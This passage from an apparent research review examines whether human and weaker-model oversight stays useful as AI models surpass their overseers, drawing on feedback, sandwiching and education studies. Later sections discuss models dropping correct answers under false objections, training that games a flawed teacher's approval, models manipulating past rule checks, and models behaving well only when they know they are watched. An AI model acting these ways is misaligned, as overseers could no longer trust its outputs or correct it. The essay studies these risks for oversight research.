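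| Feedback | GPT-5 mini, AIME 2025 | o4-mini, AIME 2025 | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| Always "correct" | 90.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 75.8 |

GPT-5 mini lost much less than o4-mini, so more capable models may resist false feedback better, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The test also understates the danger because it scores each model on its best round. That score can't fall below the first-round score, so it can't show whether false objections leave a model worse off than no feedback. A model may also discount an objection it receives every time, whereas it would be more easily persuaded by the mistakes of an expert who is usually right.

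Tu and colleagues also report that better models gain more from feedback, contrary to the argument. When models reviewed their own answers, the correlation between a model's first score and its normalised gain was 0.97 and 0.83 on two coding benchmarks, 0.33 on AIME and 0.24 on OmniMath. Taking the best of 20 rounds exaggerates this pattern, because a few points gained by luck raise normalised gain most for strong models.

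### Comments from a weaker critic

The main reply to the argument is that finding a fault in work can be easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. If experts can check work they could not have done, their feedback can remain useful after the model surpasses them.

Jin and colleagues tested this reply with critics that were much weaker than the learner and supplied no labels. The learner answered a question, the critic commented on the answer, and the learner revised it. The critic could solve only 40.0% of the AIME problems itself.

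| Task | Learner | Critic | Learner alone | After the critique | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 0.12 |
| GPQA science questions | Phi-4 (14B) | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 50.5 | 52.0 | 0.03 |
| IFEval | Phi-4 (14B) | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61.6 | 72.1 | 0.27 |

The gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. When the learner had two or four attempts and a problem counted as solved if any final answer was right, the critique made no difference. The result is encouraging, but it could easily be chance.

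The same critic and learner gained 10.5 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. They gained only 1.5 points on the science questions. This supports the reply for faults visible in the answer itself. A critic can notice that an answer is too short without being able to write a better one, but a wrong choice on a graduate-level physics question may look just like a right one.

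However, the learner also revised its answer, and the experiment had no control in which it revised without a critique. Another test by Jin and colleagues suggests that revision explains much of the gain. They took a critique written for one of the learner's answers and used it to revise all its other answers to the same question. With 16 attempts on IFEval, the learner met the instructions at least once on 77.8% of prompts without a critique, 88.5% with a random critique reused across answers, and 90.8% when every answer had its own. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require the critic to find the fault in a particular answer. The critique may simply have prompted the learner to reread the instructions.

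Jin and colleagues also compared good critiques, which had previously led the learner from a wrong answer to a right one, with bad critiques, which had done the reverse. On GPQA, the learner was right at least once in 16 attempts on 92.4% of questions with a good critique, 83.3% with a bad one and 83.8% with none. Random guessing would score 99% on this measure, so it partly rewards varied answers.

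Some of these differences may also be noise. As Jin and colleagues describe the procedure, the good and bad conditions should be identical with a single attempt, since there is only one critique to choose from. Yet their single-attempt scores on IFEval were 73.8% and 68.3%.

The net gain also doesn't show how many right answers the learner changed to wrong ones after critique. On AIME, the learner was wrong 28.3% of the time and gained 3.3 points. The critiques fixed 12% of its errors if it kept all its right answers, but 24% if it lost 5% of them. At the second pair of rates, the critiques would lower accuracy once the learner's error rate fell below about 17%.

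### Training on a weak critic's comments

Jin and colleagues then trained the learner so that it would no longer need the critic:

1. The learner writes eight answers to each question, and the critic comments on each one.
2. The learner revises each answer after reading the comment.
3. A filter keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
4. Training adjusts the learner so that the probabilities it gives each next word without the comment move towards those it gives with the comment.

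The procedure then repeats with the updated learner, whose answers contain new mistakes. Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter learner with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the training questions, but fell to 39.3% after ten. The test had only 121 questions, and 42.7% was the learner's highest score on it.

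The filter needs the correct answers, so this method still depends on someone who knows them. The filter also discards the false corrections that lead to wrong answers, which are the ones that matter most to the diminishing-value argument. These experiments therefore show only that a weak critic can add something to a reliable answer key.

### Comments compared with reliable verdicts

Tu and colleagues compared feedback from a weaker model with a verdict on whether each answer was right. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini reviewed each other's work.

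| Learner and task | Feedback from the other model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, AIME 2025 | 94.4 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5, OmniMath | 74.5 | 82.8 |

On AIME, the other model's feedback worked as well as the verdicts, but on OmniMath, GPT-5 did 8.3 points worse with GPT-5 mini's feedback. Tu and colleagues conclude that a model's feedback can replace verdicts only if the reviewer is good enough at the task.

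This result can be consistent with the weak-critic results because the two studies use different baselines. Jin and colleagues compared a weak critic with no critic, while Tu and colleagues compared a weak critic with perfect marking. A weak critic can improve on no feedback and still be less useful than perfect marking. Testing whether GPT-5 mini's comments helped on OmniMath would require comparing the 74.5% score with GPT-5's score after the same number of rounds without feedback.

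A second difference is what the critic has to know. A critic usually has to solve the problem or check every step to say whether an answer is right. GPT-5 mini could do this for nearly all the AIME problems but failed more than a third of the OmniMath sample at its first attempt. A critic needs to know much less to suggest checking a boundary case, because the learner can decide whether the suggestion matters. But a critic who can't judge the answer can't reliably tell the learner when to stop revising.

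Reliable verdicts of "right" or "wrong" help a great deal. Across the models that Tu and colleagues tested, the best scores on OmniMath averaged 65.2% without feedback, 67.5% with the model's own feedback and 79.6% with verdicts. On GPQA, where models can eliminate options, verdicts raised the average from 80.0% to 99.5%. An expert who can give only a verdict may therefore help more than a critic who writes detailed comments but can't tell which answers need them.

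Adding comments to verdicts can still help. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the solve rate on AIME problems was 76.7% with both, 70.0% with verdicts alone and 60.0% with comments alone. On a coding benchmark, it was 81.2% with both, 78.1% with verdicts alone and 57.8% with comments alone. On OmniMath, it was slightly lower with both than with verdicts alone, at 73.5% against 74.5%. The gaps between using both and using verdicts alone amount to only two AIME problems, four coding tasks and two OmniMath problems.

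The critic also needs access to whatever would reveal the fault. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions require facts from outside the models' training data, most models did worse when they reviewed their own answers than when they retried without feedback.

The two studies also used different models, and Jin and colleagues ran one round while Tu and colleagues ran up to 20. Testing the same learner and critic with comments, with verdicts and with unaided revision would show how much each difference matters.

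### The first sandwiching experiment

For their sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues recruited ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each of two tasks. One task was MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words and where participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. Each person answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then 100 others without it.

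The results leave out one participant from each task. Without help, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, well above the assistant, so they did not fit the design.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
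| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation to look for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and checked them against the story. They still missed many errors. When the four participants' combined vote reached the highest level of confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the MMLU questions and 12% of the QuALITY questions.

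*Confirmation Bias* (2026), a shorter version of Recchia and colleagues' study, offers a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 turns and those that ended in a wrong one averaged 5.6, and participants did best when they asked the model nothing. Harder questions could produce the same pattern, since participants may ask more about them and still get them wrong.

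A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole result. If people guess among four options whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 57.2% means they know about 43% of the answers. If the model gets 57.2% of the remaining questions right, the pair scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756, almost exactly the 75.4% observed. The calculation relies on two assumptions that are probably not quite true: that people are always right when they think they know, and that the model does equally well on questions they know and questions they don't.

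The gain from this strategy is the share of answers people know multiplied by the model's error rate. It was about 18 points for the 2022 assistant but would be about two points for a model that is right 95% of the time. The gain would disappear if people were wrong as often as the model on the questions they felt sure about.

The scores don't describe oversight of current models. GPT-5 mini reached about 80% on GPQA in Tu and colleagues' tests, and it no longer has the weak arithmetic that participants learned to watch for. The QuALITY result is better evidence for the reply because participants couldn't have known the answers in advance. The model found a relevant passage and the person checked it. This approach may still work with a stronger model if the person has the text.

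### Oversight compared with deference

Steyvers and Kumar (2024) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a person overseeing a more accurate model can improve just by following its advice. A stricter test is whether the person and the model together do better than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues made this comparison in two experiments, and in both the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

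In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, then gave a final answer, spending about seven minutes on each question. Half also read arguments a model had written for both options.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, which was not reliably different from 75%. The others scored 69%, which was reliably worse. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but the overall difference between the two groups was not significant.

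The published figures allow an estimate of how often these overseers corrected the model's errors and how often they introduced new ones. The model was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them (37.5%) reached the right answer anyway. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. If the model is wrong on a quarter of the questions, people correcting it at these rates would fix errors on about 9% of all questions and introduce new ones on about 13%. They would improve on the model only if it were wrong on more than about a third of the questions. The 37.5% also overstates how well participants corrected errors on their own, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model's own messages included arguments for the right answer.

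The second experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received six questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group outperformed the model, even though participants had up to about 1,700 hours in total for research. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the list did significantly worse than those without it. In the second wave, which offered a bonus for each correct answer, the two groups did not differ significantly.

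For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly, specialists judged that only 39% of the suggestions it listed were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The share was 55% among the suggestions it had marked as high priority.

People also became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

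Searching for a contradiction and finding none can justify more confidence in a single answer. Suppose research reveals a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and seems to reveal one for 5% of right answers. Finding nothing should then multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, while finding a contradiction should divide them by six. But someone who weighed the evidence this way would on average become less confident in wrong answers, measured in log-odds, the scale that Recchia and colleagues used. Their participants on average became more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that they overestimated how often their research would expose a mistake.

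These results concern laypeople, two-option questions and models from 2023, and the model gave a wrong answer to only 12 questions in the second experiment. A surgeon or a contract lawyer might have found many more of the errors. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested, but they know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges given only a leading model's argument for its chosen answer.

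### When the model is better than the person

Research on other kinds of AI assistance shows a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured the effect of combining humans and AI with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

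| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same comparison, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same comparison, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

One research team produced both outcomes with the same study design and an AI that was 73% accurate. People identified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. They detected 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with help, so accepting the AI's answer every time would have been more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

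This is the clearest evidence for the diminishing-value argument, but in over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. An expert who comments and lets the model decide could do less damage, provided the model keeps its correct answers when challenged. Most of the results also come from choosing between fixed options. In the 34 results where people created something, such as text or images, the average effect was +0.19, which was significantly better than for decisions but not significantly different from zero. Recchia and colleagues add that the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023.

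People may also do badly in these experiments because they have no chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. The average effect was +0.12 with this information and −0.17 without it. When the AI also explained its answers, the averages were +0.30 with the information and −0.31 without it. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing unless people can learn which explanations to distrust.

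The estimates are imprecise, and both positive averages are compatible with no effect. No experiment in the collection varied whether people saw the correct answers, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary this.

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, which could help explain why they got better results than Recchia and colleagues, who did not. But accuracy in the Bowman study rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so any learning must have been small or very fast. Showing the answers is also impossible for tasks nobody can mark. Bowman and colleagues planned to have people practise on a different task with known answers instead, which would work only if learning to spot a model's mistakes on one task helps on another.

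## Where comparisons with human learners fail

People who design training for models often borrow ideas from teaching and child-rearing. These ideas can be useful, because psychologists have studied for decades how the benefit of help changes as a learner improves, but they can also mislead, because a person and a model may respond to help in the same way for different reasons.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's progress can resemble a child's development without the two sharing any mechanism. Children learn through interaction, within biological limits and with help from other people, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next word in a fixed body of text. The paper therefore calls for experiments that change the training data, its order or the model's design, and check whether the model's development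 changes as the theory being tested predicts.

### Vygotsky's zone of proximal development

Vygotsky defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help from an adult or a more capable peer. In his example, two ten-year-olds working alone both solve problems at an eight-year-old's level. With help, one reaches a twelve-year-old's level and the other only a nine-year-old's. Vygotsky argued that the two have different prospects, because help reveals abilities that are still maturing.

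He also argued that children internalise the help. For example, an adult might remind a child to look at the picture on a puzzle's box, and later the child looks without being reminded. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the related term "scaffolding" in 1976 for support that lets a child complete a task they could not do alone. A good tutor gives less of this support as the child improves.

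*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains that studies of how children learn to talk describe similar help. Adults often repeat a child's faulty sentence in a correct form, and Chouinard and Clark (2003) linked these reformulations to learning. Sometimes a parent's "hm?" is enough to make a child repair a sentence. Saxton and colleagues found that corrections have both an immediate and a later effect.

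Models show the immediate effect of feedback, and simply telling them to try again can produce much of it, like the parent's "hm?". However, help in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A system can save notes for later conversations, but the model is then receiving the help again and still needs it. Only training can make the benefit last, and it doesn't always succeed.

Which problems are "within reach" also depends on how many attempts the model makes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula to three invented problems. A problem counts as solved when that chance exceeds one half.

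| Pass rate alone | Pass rate with a hint | One attempt | Eight attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | Solved only with the hint | Solved alone | Solved alone |
| 1% | 30% | Out of reach | Solved only with the hint | Solved alone |
| 0.01% | 5% | Out of reach | Out of reach | Solved only with the hint |

Each problem is in the model's zone at one number of attempts and outside it at the others. A child who tries again remembers what failed, gets tired and may learn from the attempt. A model with fixed weights can make 100 fresh attempts at the same level of ability.

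Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, argues that language models do what Vygotsky's circle called primitive thinking, continuing familiar practices without reasoning about objects and their relations. For example, a model may play good chess by completing a sequence of moves, without any concept of a chess piece. Children learn to think with symbols because adults treat the sounds they make as meaningful. When a toddler says something like "duck", her grandfather assumes she wants to visit the pond and takes her there, which teaches her what the sound achieves. Wallis proposes that models also need to be taught symbolic thinking.

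His argument rests on interpretation rather than experiment. Chess notation lists only moves, but a model could keep track of the pieces internally. The comparison also fails in the pond example, because the grandfather's response changes the toddler, while a user's response has no lasting effect on a model unless a developer trains it on the conversation.

Vygotsky's claim about the two ten-year-olds can still be tested on models. Researchers could take models with the same unaided score but different scores with a standard set of hints, train them identically, and compare their unaided scores afterwards. If the models that did better with hints also learned more, assisted scores would measure something that unaided scores miss. Cui and Sachan's fine-tuning experiment gives some support, since their model learned faster when it began with examples where they expected demonstrations to help.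 However, they compared examples for one model, not how much different models could learn.

### A teacher that changes its language level

Salhan and colleagues tested whether a teacher should match its language to the learner's level. Their student was a BabyLM, a small model trained on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters, in this case 100 million words. It had 125 million parameters and wrote mostly grammatical sentences, but it could not hold a conversation. When asked what it liked to do in summer, it replied "What's the matter?" and then said it was getting angry.

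In the first experiment, the student model continued transcripts of telephone conversations, and a larger teacher model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a better version of each reply. Training then made the student more likely to produce the teacher's version and less likely to produce its own original. Salhan and colleagues compared two training methods, and the one that kept the student closer to the teacher's replies gave slightly better results.

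The second experiment used a different teacher, BlenderBot 3B, and controlled the difficulty of its language with the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a scale for language learners. The teacher wrote five candidate replies, another model estimated the level of each, and the system chose one by combining the teacher's ranking with the target level. Over five rounds, the target rose from A2, an elementary level, to C2, the highest. A separate run reversed the order.

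If learners benefit from language just above their current level, the student should do better when it starts with easy language. The table gives the student's average score on a set of language tests and a combined measure of how varied and connected its writing was.

| Teacher's language | Language tests | Writing measure |
|---|---|---|
| No control of level, better training method | 30.899 | 0.496 |
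| Easy to hard, after one round | 30.983 | 0.386 |
| Easy to hard, after five rounds | 30.727 | 0.465 |
| Hard to easy, after five rounds | 30.728 | 0.399 |

On the language tests, the two orders finished 0.001 points apart, and the score in the easy-to-hard run fell a little in every round after the first. The average is crude because it combines percentages with results on a scale close to 0 to 1, so four of the nine results hardly affect it. Easy-to-hard teaching scored higher on the writing measure, but the reversed run had reached 0.458 one round earlier, so the difference may be noise. The amount of text the student could process at once mattered far more than the order. With the first experiment's better training method, a version that handled 4,096 tokens scored 27.3, and one that handled 1,024 scored 30.9.

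This is a weak test of scaffolding because the level of the teacher's language followed a fixed schedule. It did not get easier when the student struggled, as a parent's might. It is also unclear how the student trained. According to the method description, it learned to prefer the teacher's replies to its own, but the discussion attributes the limited gains to a lack of such preference feedback. The two experiments are also hard to compare because they used different teachers.

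The study tested whether order matters, and on the main measure it did not. In a better test of scaffolding, a teacher would adjust the difficulty of its language to one student's recent success. A second, identical student would then get the same sequence of levels, regardless of its own results. Because both would see equally difficult language, any extra learning by the first student would be due to the adjustment.

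Some student models may be too weak for either kind of teaching. In preliminary experiments, models trained on fewer than 100 million words often repeated themselves or became incoherent during the exchanges, even when they did well on standard language tests.

### The expertise reversal effect

Guidance that helps a beginner can hold back someone who knows the subject. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. A novice may learn more from a detailed worked example than from trying to solve the problem, while a more experienced student learns more from trying to solve it. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2003, and Kalyuga set out the theory in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007).

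The expertise reversal effect occurs when guidance helps novices but harms experts, compared with the same alternative. If guidance adds ten points to a novice's score and two to an expert's, it still helps both, so the benefit has shrunk but not reversed.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, and those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less, by 0.428. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and the meta-analysis included few studies of primary schools. The finding is therefore mainly about what students already know, not about stages of childhood. Kalyuga defines expertise in a similarly narrow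 way, under which a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper.

Experts and novices usually differ in more than knowledge. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) avoided this problem by randomly choosing some of its 93 students to become relative "experts" in statistical data analysis. These students received a clearer introductory text with more examples and illustrations. Only some students in each group then received explanations. The expertise reversal effect appeared when students had to apply their knowledge to something new, but not when they only had to remember it.

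Kalyuga attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new pieces of information at a time. Novices without guidance search by trial and error, which uses up this capacity. Experts can treat many details as one unit because they have organised knowledge in long-term memory. When they receive guidance they don't need, comparing it with what they already know takes up capacity they could have used to learn. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* treats this as part of a more general effect, in which difficulty depends on how many elements a learner must relate at once. Motivation may also contribute, since experts can feel that close guidance takes away their independence.

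Some results with models look similar, but most do not show a reversal. The written rubrics in Ye and Benton's study helped only the weaker model, but the stronger one recovered almost as much of the gap with them as without them. In the 8-puzzle study, more informative feedback lowered GPT-5-Thinking's score under one prompt, but it didn't help the weakest model either.

Kajitsuka and colleagues' arithmetic task is closer to the human case, since training on worked solutions helped the smallest student model and usually harmed the largest. But the training may have overwritten a skill the larger model already had, which is a different mechanism from overloaded working memory in people.

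A model can keep a worked solution of several thousand words in its prompt, and these experiments don't show that it has a human-like limit of a few new items. Irrelevant text can still distract it, and guidance can lead it away from a method it would have used successfully. Training with unnecessary hints can leave it dependent on them. Each of these problems could produce the same pattern of scores seen in human learners.

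A language model can also predict the expertise reversal effect without showing it. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) described 120 imaginary students to GPT-3.5, each with two mathematical skills rated from 1 to 5, and had it predict how well they would do after different kinds of instruction. Its predictions reproduced the effect, which it may have learned about from its training text. When language models had to answer as the students, they often solved the problems perfectly despite the limits in the students' descriptions.

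To separate the possible causes in models, researchers could give a strong and a weak model the same problems with one of three texts of equal length: a worked solution that uses the strong model's usual method, a correct solution that uses another method, or irrelevant material. If only the second text harmed the strong model, the cause would probably be a conflict between methods. If the irrelevant text did as much harm as the others, length or distraction would be enough to explain it. If the familiar solution did harm but the irrelevant text did not, the result would match Kalyuga's theory most closely. Researchers could then test the models on new kinds of problems, without any text, to see whether the result also holds for learning.

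### Feedback that lowers performance

Feedback can also make people do worse. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from about 23,700 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases. If the effects were normally distributed, a mean of 0.41 with a third of them below zero would imply a standard deviation of about 0.95. The average therefore poorly predicts what feedback will do in a particular case.

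They explain the variation by where feedback directs attention. Comments about the task can help a person correct a mistake or learn a better method, but those that draw attention to the self can make the person think about their ability or reputation instead. In their analysis, feedback became less effective as attention moved from the task towards the self. Even an accurate comment can have this effect, and praise can be as distracting as criticism.

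Models can also do worse after feedback, but a well-documented cause is that they give up correct answers when someone objects. For example, o4-mini solved fewer problems when Tu and colleagues kept telling it that it was wrong. A more accurate expert would prevent this because the problem was false information. But accurate feedback might still hurt a person's performance, since even a true comment can make someone self-conscious.

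A model might also respond badly to personal criticism. Researchers could test this by pointing out the same mistake with and without a remark about the model's general ability. But a lower score after the remark would not show that the model had become self-conscious. Models learn from text in which discouraged people make mistakes or give up, so the model might only be continuing that pattern. Researchers could learn more by varying whether the claimed mistake is real and how confident or expert the critic claims to be, which would show whether the model responds to evidence or to authority.

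The mixed results from human learners suggest a better way to report experiments with models. An average gain can hide a good deal of harm, so researchers should publish how many wrong answers the feedback corrected, how many right answers it made wrong, and what share of tasks or models did worse.

Useful information can help both people and models. *Language and Experience* (2025) compared people with a computational model of social learning as they learned to play games. Compared with experience alone, advice written by the model improved a normalised measure of performance over the course of learning by 0.15 for people and 0.088 for other copies of the model.

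The same advice did not suit people and models equally well. Copies of the model learned better from model-written advice than from messages written by people, even when the model based its advice on human games. The difference was 0.21 on the same scale. The study attributes this advantage to the model's messages being fuller and the copies using them more reliably. A human expert's advice may therefore need rewriting before a model can get the most from it. An experiment could test this by changing only the wording of the advice.

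### The child machine and model raising

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested building a machine that resembles a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He treated the initial program and its education as two parts of one problem, as Drechsler and Plump (2026) recount in *Formal Raising*. Rewards and punishments would be only part of the education. He expected that the teacher might not fully understand what was happening inside the machine.

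Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, apply a similar idea to language models. Developers usually train a model on a huge collection of text first and teach it to behave well afterwards. Aydin and colleagues argue that values added this late are superficial. Users can often get around them with a clever prompt, and further training can weaken them by accident. They propose redesigning the training text in five ways:

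- Present everything from the viewpoint of a single "I". For example, the text of *Moby Dick* would begin with a remark that "I" am reading it today.
- Turn facts into experiences. A kind grandfather might explain sustainable forestry and teach care for the land at the same time.
- Include scripted conversations in which the "I" takes part as a student, friend or family member.
- Move from simple to difficult material, such as from definitions of honesty to cases of corruption and then to ethical dilemmas in medicine and law.
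- Include the intended values from the first word of training.

Aydin and colleagues expect this to tie the model's knowledge and skills so closely to its values that it would be hard to use one against the other. The expert would also influence the model earlier, through the text it learns from, so there might be less to correct later.

They offer this as a proposal and report no experiments. They also warn against relying too heavily on human analogies, but point out that people are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has experience of aligning. The difficulties they acknowledge include choosing the values, rewriting an enormous amount of text, and persuading companies to give up a neutral base model adaptable to many products. They suggest that an existing model could do the rewriting. It might be easy to manipulate in public use, but nobody would be trying to manipulate it while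 it rewrote the text.

### Formal raising

Drechsler and Plump point out that model raising leaves open how anyone would inspect the values a model has learned. Their addition, formal raising, states some values as explicit rules that a program can check during training and when the model chooses an action. Each rule has a priority, and some rules are strict. For each priority level, the program counts how many rules an action breaks:

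V(action, level) = number of rules at that level that the action breaks

It counts the rules that each of two actions breaks, starting at the highest level and moving down until the counts differ. It ranks the action that breaks fewer rules at that level higher, regardless of the counts at lower levels.

Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger that person's life, which breaks a rule with priority 100. Lying breaks a rule with priority 50. The program chooses the lie without needing a special exception for dangerous situations, and records that the lie still broke a rule.

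Strict rules come before all the others. In the published program, the rule against discrimination is strict but the rule protecting life is not. The program would therefore choose an action that endangers a life over a discriminatory action that protects it. Drechsler and Plump present their ordering only as an illustration and want people to be able to inspect and change it. An expert reviewing written rules can find a consequence like this before training, which would be much harder if the values were spread through millions of stories.

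When two actions break the same number of rules at every level, the program reports that the rules do not determine which is better. Drechsler and Plump suggest using these cases to request human input or to create new training examples. This would be a practical way to direct an expert's time, but it would miss cases where the rules give a clear but wrong answer. Their demonstration only compares actions already labeled with terms such as "deliberate lie". It does not train a model or work out the labels from a conversation.

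### How a model differs from a child

Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. By the time an expert corrects a language model, it has learned from an enormous amount of text. A correction may bring out something the model already knows, which is why a single example with a random label could help in the elicitation experiments. Model raising would change the text, but the model would still learn most of what it knows before a real teacher corrected it. Its kind grandfather would be a character written by another model, and the student model could copy any consistent mistake in that model's values.

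Researchers could still test the claim about early values by training two models on the same facts and the same amount of text about values, spread throughout training for one model and placed at the end for the other. They could then measure how much harmful fine-tuning it takes to change each model's behaviour. If the amounts of text differed, the model with early values might be more stable only because it had seen more examples.

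Models also don't acquire skills in the order a parent or teacher would expect. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. For example, a plant pot can hold a hot cup of coffee when there is no cardboard sleeve, although a coffee lid is more obviously related to coffee. Children aged three to seven made the useful choice 85% of the time. The language models of the time could write essays and computer programs but did much worse than the children.

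Those models are out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. But it does show that a model can do a task people find advanced and still fail at one they find easy. A teacher can often assume that a student who understands calculus can add fractions, but an expert has to test a model on both. The BabyLM experiment also found no order effect, which gives some reason to doubt that models need material in the order that suits children, though that experiment concerned language difficulty, not values.

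Children also seek comfort and attention, and they care how others react. Yiu and colleagues describe research showing that children copy what a person meant to do and leave out apparent mistakes. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to want anyone's approval, because it works by making high-scoring outputs more likely. Aydin and colleagues observe that children can become decent people without learning explicit rules, but this may depend on social motives that a model has not inherited.

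A model could learn to imitate those motives from text, but training it on a story in which "I" agree with my grandfather about kindness mainly teaches it to predict the agreement. Researchers could test whether the lesson affects its behaviour by giving it a task where breaking a promise would raise its score and the instructions don't mention values. If model raising works as its proponents expect, the model should keep the promise more often than a conventionally trained one.

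Training can also exploit flaws in the teacher's approval. Children learn what pleases their parents too, but parents see them in many situations, and children have goals besides approval. Training lacks these limits and can reinforce any feature that raises the score, including one the teacher would reject on closer inspection. The over-optimisation in Ye and Benton's experiments is an example.

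Formal rules would not remove this problem. Drechsler and Plump note that a decision can follow the rules correctly and still be wrong if the system has labelled manipulation as honest persuasion. If developers rewarded a model for passing the check, the model could learn forms of manipulation that the labels miss. Experts could look for this by judging a sample of outputs without seeing the labels. If the program found fewer violations but the experts did not, the model would be learning to pass the check instead of learning the values behind it.

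Finally, a model may overtake its teacher while the teacher is still responsible for it. Children often overtake their parents, but usually over many years, and other adults can judge what they do. Model raising describes a possible student that knows as much as its teacher and has more stable values, but does not explain how the teacher would correct a student that knew more.

Croeser and Eckersley (2019), in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned with this possibility. They draw on theories of parenting in which children are expected to develop goals and views their parents do not share. Under these theories, a parent's power over a child is open to question, and parents should encourage independence while protecting the child and others from harm. Croeser and Eckersley think that if AI systems become conscious or much more autonomous,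 developers should reconsider how much control they exercise. Some of their advice already applies, such as expecting training data to contain the prejudices of the society that produced it.

The argument for independence is harder to apply to a model that has become more capable than its overseer. Parents can relax their control gradually because they have seen how a child behaves in situations similar to adult life. Good behaviour on work that an overseer can check is weaker evidence about work that the overseer cannot check, especially if the model can tell the two apart. Researchers could train a model under non-expert supervision on easy tasks and have experts assess its behaviour on harder ones. If the good behaviour carried over, even when the model had evidence that nobody could check its work, the comparison with a child who has grown up well would be more convincing.

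## Designing oversight when the benefit changes

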